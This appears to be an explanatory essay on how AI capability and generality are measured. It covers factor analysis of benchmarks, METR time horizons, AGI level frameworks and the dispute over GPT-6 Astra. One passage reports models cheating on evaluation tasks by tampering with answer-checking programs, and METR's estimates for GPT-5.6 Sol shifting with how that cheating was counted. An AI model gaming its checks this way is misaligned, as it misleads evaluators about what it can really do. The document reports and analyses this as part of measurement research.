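The Epoch index is based on the assumption that one number can summarise a model's ability. Researchers can use *factor analysis* to test how reasonable this assumption is. They give many tests to many models and look for a few hidden dimensions that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one dimension accounts for much of the pattern, they call it a *general factor*. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904.

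Early studies of language models disagreed about how many dimensions were needed to describe the models' abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in a sample of only 29 models, which the researchers identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the *variance*, the differences between models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tests, and correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two factors. Given these correlations, finding separate factors doesn't rule out a broader ability behind all three.

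*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general ability in language models' results on 12 tests. This general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. A statistical model with only this factor fitted the data poorly, so the researchers added a weaker factor for specialised knowledge, reading and writing.

Later studies found much the same. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one dimension explained 75% of the variance across eight kinds of task in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found 75%, using 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. It takes this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

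*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, with one dimension explaining 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% usually found in people. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. The 90% figure is the least reliable, because some of the paper's correlations come from as few as five models. With so few, one unusual model can make a correlation look much stronger or weaker than it is.

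Together, these studies are strong evidence that models that do well on one popular benchmark tend to do well on others. Much of this is because developers make models larger and train them on more text, which improves many skills at once. In the 29-model study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In the 12-test study, size explained only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor, so other differences between models must matter too.

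### Why a general factor doesn't measure generality

A general factor describes a group of models, so it can't show how general any one of them is. If three models score 20, 50 and 80 on one test and each get the same score again on a second, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation. Replacing the models that scored 20 and 80 with two specialists, one scoring 40 and 60 and the other 60 and 40, makes the correlation perfectly negative. The general factor disappears, although the model that scored 50 on both tests has the same abilities.

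The share of variance that a general factor explains also depends on how different the models are. A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones will usually produce a strong general factor, because the large models beat the tiny ones at almost everything. Among ten leading models, differences are more likely to reflect specialisation.

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure for individual agents in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* (2021). They plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. The area under this curve is the agent's *capability*. *Generality* is high if the agent succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it. It is low if the agent fails some easy tasks but solves some hard ones. One can calculate it from the spread of the curve:

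spread = √(2 × area under (difficulty × success rate) − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Here are three imaginary agents on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Fairly even | 100% up to 4, 50% from 4 to 6, then 0% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

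All three have the same capability, and a simple average over tasks spread evenly along the scale would rank them equal. The even agent is far more predictable, since one can tell from a task's difficulty whether the agent will succeed. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing above it would be just as general, though much less capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality do not always go together in real people, animals and AI systems either.

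The measure needs a scale of difficulty that makes sense for every agent being compared. Multiplying large numbers is hard for people and easy for a calculator. If testers rate difficulty by how people do, a program that is good at arithmetic and bad at everything else will look uneven. If they rate it by the number of computing steps, the same tasks may rank quite differently.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) deals with this by splitting difficulty into 18 separate scales. Raters use written rules to score how much of each ability a question demands. A question about a chemical reaction might demand a lot of scientific knowledge but only a little arithmetic. Testers can then estimate a model's level on each scale by comparing its successes and failures with the demands of the questions.

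These levels don't depend on which other models took the tests. If a much stronger model appears, an older model keeps its levels, though the older model's score on the Epoch index may shift slightly. Researchers can also use the demands to predict whether a model will succeed at a new task, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark. But combining the 18 levels into a single ranking requires choosing weights for them. Someone also had to decide which 18 demands to include and how to define each level.

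### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task difficulty on one easily understood scale, the time skilled people take to finish the task. It has models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the human time at which its curve passes 50%. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It may also fail at a task that takes people five minutes.

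Time horizons and the Epoch index largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, an increase of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

However, a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, two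 models with almost the same ability can have very different horizons.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, and it has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody finished. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under other assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers by as much as they differed from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also leaves the ranking of models unchanged, so horizons are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting what a model can do in an hour.

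### How the pass mark can reverse a ranking

METR also reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its original set of tasks, two models from late 2025 changed places between the two pass marks:

| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Opus had a flatter curve than Codex-Max, so it did better on long tasks but was less dependable on short ones. Based on the figures in the table, the two curves cross for tasks of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 74% of the time. Opus therefore ranks first if the pass mark is below 74%, and Codex-Max ranks first if it is higher. Someone who can check the work and try again might prefer Opus, but Codex-Max might be the better choice when the first attempt needs to be right.

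Neither lead was secure. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the estimate for Codex-Max. The 5-minute gap at 80% is around the end of a range of task lengths in which, according to Fithian's analysis, longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, but that the 50% horizon had begun to rise faster. The commenter also passes on a suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. If so, the 80% ranking would be safer to use, at least for models whose 50% horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks.

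Cheating creates an even larger uncertainty. A model might, for example, tamper with the program that checks its answer. Suppose it attempts a task ten times, solves it properly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether the task falls within the model's 50% horizon therefore depends on how the tester treats cheating.

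METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, and considered none of these estimates robust. At 11.3 hours Sol would rank below Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had put at 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026, but at 71 hours it would be far ahead. Counting cheating as failure seems the best rule for ranking models by what they can be trusted to do, but it may underestimate their skill, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

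METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

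Most benchmarks leave out work of this kind because computers can't easily check it, so a ranking based on them may not apply to it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar complaint about research inside AI companies. It cites OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The two trends are hard to compare, because the tasks people give a model at work may change as it improves. But the data are a good reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of several hours can do any job of that length.

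## Human level as a point on the scale, and the case against a single scale

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons mainly rank models against one another. Many people would rather know whether a model has reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means it can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. If intelligence has degrees, AGI is a threshold on the scale, and researchers have proposed ways to grade how close a system is to it. Other writers deny that there is a single scale.

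### A grid of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To grade its English writing, for example, they would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and it has only two values, narrow and general. Their examples date from 2023:

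| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
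| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess program | None yet |

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were only at the Emerging level (level 1) on most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. A system doesn't need a body to be placed on the grid, but a general system must be able to learn new skills.

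Several rival definitions of AGI describe different levels. Some researchers claimed that the language models of 2023 were AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues call this Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues consider closer to Exceptional. People who use these two definitions could agree about everything a model can do and disagree only about which level to call AGI.

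The word "most" can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose one system is Expert at six of ten tasks and useless at the other four, while another is Competent at all ten. The grid ranks the first system higher, as an Expert AGI. The ranking also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. If they split two of the four failed tasks into three tasks each, the first system would be Expert at only six of 14 tasks and would lose its rank.

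The grid leaves some pairs of systems unranked. Stockfish has a higher performance level than the ChatGPT of 2023, but ChatGPT is more general, so neither ranks above the other. The grid also has only two values for generality, so it can't distinguish a system that handles two fields from one that handles twenty if both count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for this limitation. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

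Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can assign levels with confidence until there is a standard set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their grid, finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of more than a century of human test results. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and 100 points count as AGI:

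| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
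| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90 could score zero there, which they compare to amnesia. A system with 9 points for each of the ten abilities would also total 90, and it would be far more useful to someone who wanted an assistant to learn a job over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

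A strength can also make a weakness harder to notice. Developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by putting a lot of text, such as an entire codebase, into its working memory each time. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is expensive and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated knowledge.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because a high score for one ability can then make up for failure at another. Other kinds of average allow less of this. A *geometric mean* multiplies the scores together and takes a root, while a *harmonic mean* is lower still for uneven scores. With two abilities, they can reverse a ranking:

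| System | Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Even | 40 and 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three are cases of one formula, in which a number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

score = (average of each ability's score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

The ordinary average has p = 1 and the harmonic mean p = −1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 7%. (Fourati started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the table.)

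This method penalises GPT-5's missing memory, but it also requires arbitrary choices. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Using the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if that number is a millionth of full marks and about 39% if it is a hundredth. The score more than doubles, even though hardly any test could distinguish between those two levels of memory.

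Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and Fourati points out that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since an easier benchmark would have matched a higher figure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, notes that the ten-ability definition also leaves testers to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory aids to allow.

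### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, debate quickly returned to the yes-or-no question of whether AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

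Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that he had already said so in March, before Astra existed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who added that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. The foundation's president says in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that it had made clear from the start that such a score would not be proof of AGI.

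The published results don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. Astra scored 98% on a set of research-level maths problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete office work involving several steps and applications. Neither figure compares Astra with people who do that work for a living. The grid of Morris and colleagues would also require comparisons with skilled adults on a broad set of tasks.

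People with different definitions of AGI will disagree about any model that meets one definition and not the other, just as two doctors with different thresholds for a fever can disagree about a patient while reading the same thermometer. Huxiu is therefore wrong to argue that the dispute would have ended if a model had really crossed the threshold, and that the disagreement itself shows AGI hasn't arrived. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that people probably wouldn't agree even on the year it arrived.

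One Useful Thing's later review of Claude Fable 5.2, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, does define AGI, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. When the reviewer asked Fable to turn a small keyboard into a games console, it worked out how to control the keys without public instructions and wrote six games on the first try. The review still rates Fable only "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A reader can dispute this verdict by testing the model on other tasks, although "most" again leaves open how to count them.

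### Too many dimensions for one ranking

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI is moving up a single scale, from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They agree that general intelligence is a matter of degree. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

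A system can be good at one kind of goal in one environment and bad at another kind elsewhere. Each combination of goal and environment is a separate dimension, and there are a huge number of them. To rank every system on a single scale, someone would have to list the dimensions and weight each one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such list would be arbitrary. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula about as plausible will give a very different result.

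They think human level is a poor fixed point too. People treated chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. People would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space, so a standard based on what humans do well covers only a small part of what an agent could do. The results in the fifth section support part of this argument. No agent dominates another over all computable environments, and changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking.

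Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a similar doubt from Ben Goertzel, who wrote that it is "difficult to place the intelligences of all possible systems in a simple hierarchy". His own two measures of general intelligence, described in the fourth section, avoid this difficulty by using weights suited to particular goals and environments. A buyer can choose such weights to compare household robots without deciding how to rank a robot against an octopus.

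Susan Schneider describes today's chatbots as *savant systems*, which are far better than people at some things and worse at others that most adults find easy. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks would be indistinguishable from a normal person's. To meet that standard, a chatbot would need to improve at what it does badly, and its developers would also have to make it worse at what it does better than people. She concludes that superintelligence could arrive without a stage at which machines resemble us, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning might be caught off guard.

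Schneider's point doesn't by itself rule out a single scale. A machine and a person could have different mixes of abilities but the same overall intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is any well-defined overall level of intelligence to measure.

### Errors that people wouldn't make

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses combine in patterns that seem unfamiliar to people. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet image-labeling software gives it an absurd label. Critics take such errors as evidence that the software never understood the images. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 in which the software responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes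 as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

They apply the same rule to successes. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person, but the correlations behind that inference come from testing people and may not hold for AI. Among its ten scores, GPT-5 received full marks for maths but none for storing memories, whereas an adult who had mastered algebra and calculus would almost certainly remember something of yesterday's conversation.

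Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument shows that one strange mistake doesn't prove a system unintelligent, but mistakes still matter. Someone who wants software to read medical scans needs to know how often it fails on scans, however alien or consistent its reasons are. Failures on many kinds of task would also be evidence of limited generality, and the argument is only against drawing broad conclusions from one task or a few.

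### Rankings that don't depend on exact weights

Without correct weights, there is no uniquely correct score, but not every ranking is arbitrary. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead unless it counts some ability as a disadvantage. The weights do change the size of the lead. If only maths counted, GPT-5 would lead by 100% to 40%, and if only memory storage counted, the models would tie at zero.

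Some rankings hold under a wide range of weights even when neither model is better at everything. If a model beats a rival by 20 percentage points on nine abilities and loses by 30 on a tenth, its weighted average is higher as long as the tenth ability has less than 40% of the total weight. Someone still has to judge whether a weight of 40% or more would be reasonable, but this is much easier than justifying an exact weight for every ability.

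Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one comparison of this kind. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost all plausible metrics give the same result, the choice of metric hardly matters for that comparison.

Their argument is much stronger when a system is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. On the ten-ability scale, an adult with full marks for everything would still beat GPT-5 under any weights, except that they would tie if only maths, reading and writing counted. But the adult's advantage depends partly on the scale's ceiling, because a system gets no extra credit for doing better than a well-educated adult. If maths had no ceiling and a tester gave GPT-5 530% for it instead of 100%, GPT-5's average over the ten abilities would rise from 57% to 100%, the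 same as the adult's. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many points superhuman maths is worth, or how many would make up for having no long-term memory.

Robust comparisons can provide at most a partial order, which ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4 but leaves many comparisons between people and machines open. This order also depends on which goals and environments people care about. If every possible environment counted, some weightings would rank GPT-4 above GPT-5, because GPT-4 would do better in some environments.

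### Intelligence and physical strength

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the ordinary idea of intelligence against a similar objection in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), comparing intelligence to physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and countless other things. People use one word for all of these abilities because they usually go together. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer if one would win at boxing and the other could lift more. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but it may be impossible to say whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

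Scott Alexander argues that intellectual abilities correlate with each other about as strongly as physical ones do. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and of 0.76 between people's left-hand and right-hand grip strength. He grants that "strength" would be a useless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights.

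With a correlation of 0.72, and if the scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random will come in the same order on both sections only about three quarters of the time. The correlation helps most when the gap between two people is large, as between Einstein and a toddler. It can't rank Einstein against Beethoven, and Scott Alexander doesn't claim that it can. He and the two philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest, because he relies only on clear cases and their argument is strongest against close comparisons.

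They disagree more about how far the correlations extend. Scott Alexander expects them to hold across machines and species as well as people, and notes that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both maths and verbal tasks. Studies of many language models do find a strong general factor, so if a model beats other models on one popular benchmark, there is reason to expect it to beat them on others. But correlations among people and correlations among models don't show that a model and a person with the same maths score have similar abilities elsewhere. It is safer to interpret a model's score by looking at how other models with that score perform.

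### Measuring generality instead

Another response is to stop measuring intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, the breadth and reliability of a model's performance. They separate this from two assumptions they think researchers should drop: that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a hidden property called intelligence explains success at those tasks. They report that language models' results on the ARC puzzles are a poor guide to which answers people prefer or how well the models do on practical tasks.

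Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from some collection. Testers can calculate this without believing in a hidden property, and they can add new tasks as people find new uses for models. But someone still has to decide how likely each task is, and these probabilities act as weights. For example, suppose robots play handball, badminton and polo. A robot that excels at the first two but is poor at polo will rank above an all-rounder only if polo is unlikely enough to come up. Dhar and colleagues say the sample of tasks should be diverse and representative, but it can only represent a particular use or population of tasks, which the tester has to choose.

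They also add a second measure, a variant of Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality from the previous section:

spread² = area under [(difficulty − average difficulty)² × success rate]

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The average difficulty gives more weight to difficulties at which the model succeeds more often. This version can favour the weaker of two agents. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 5, and each fails at everything harder. The first has a spread of about 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5. The second has a spread of about 3.2 and a generality of 0.31, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Hernández-Orallo's original formula gives both agents unlimited generality, and a separate measure of capability ranks the second one higher.
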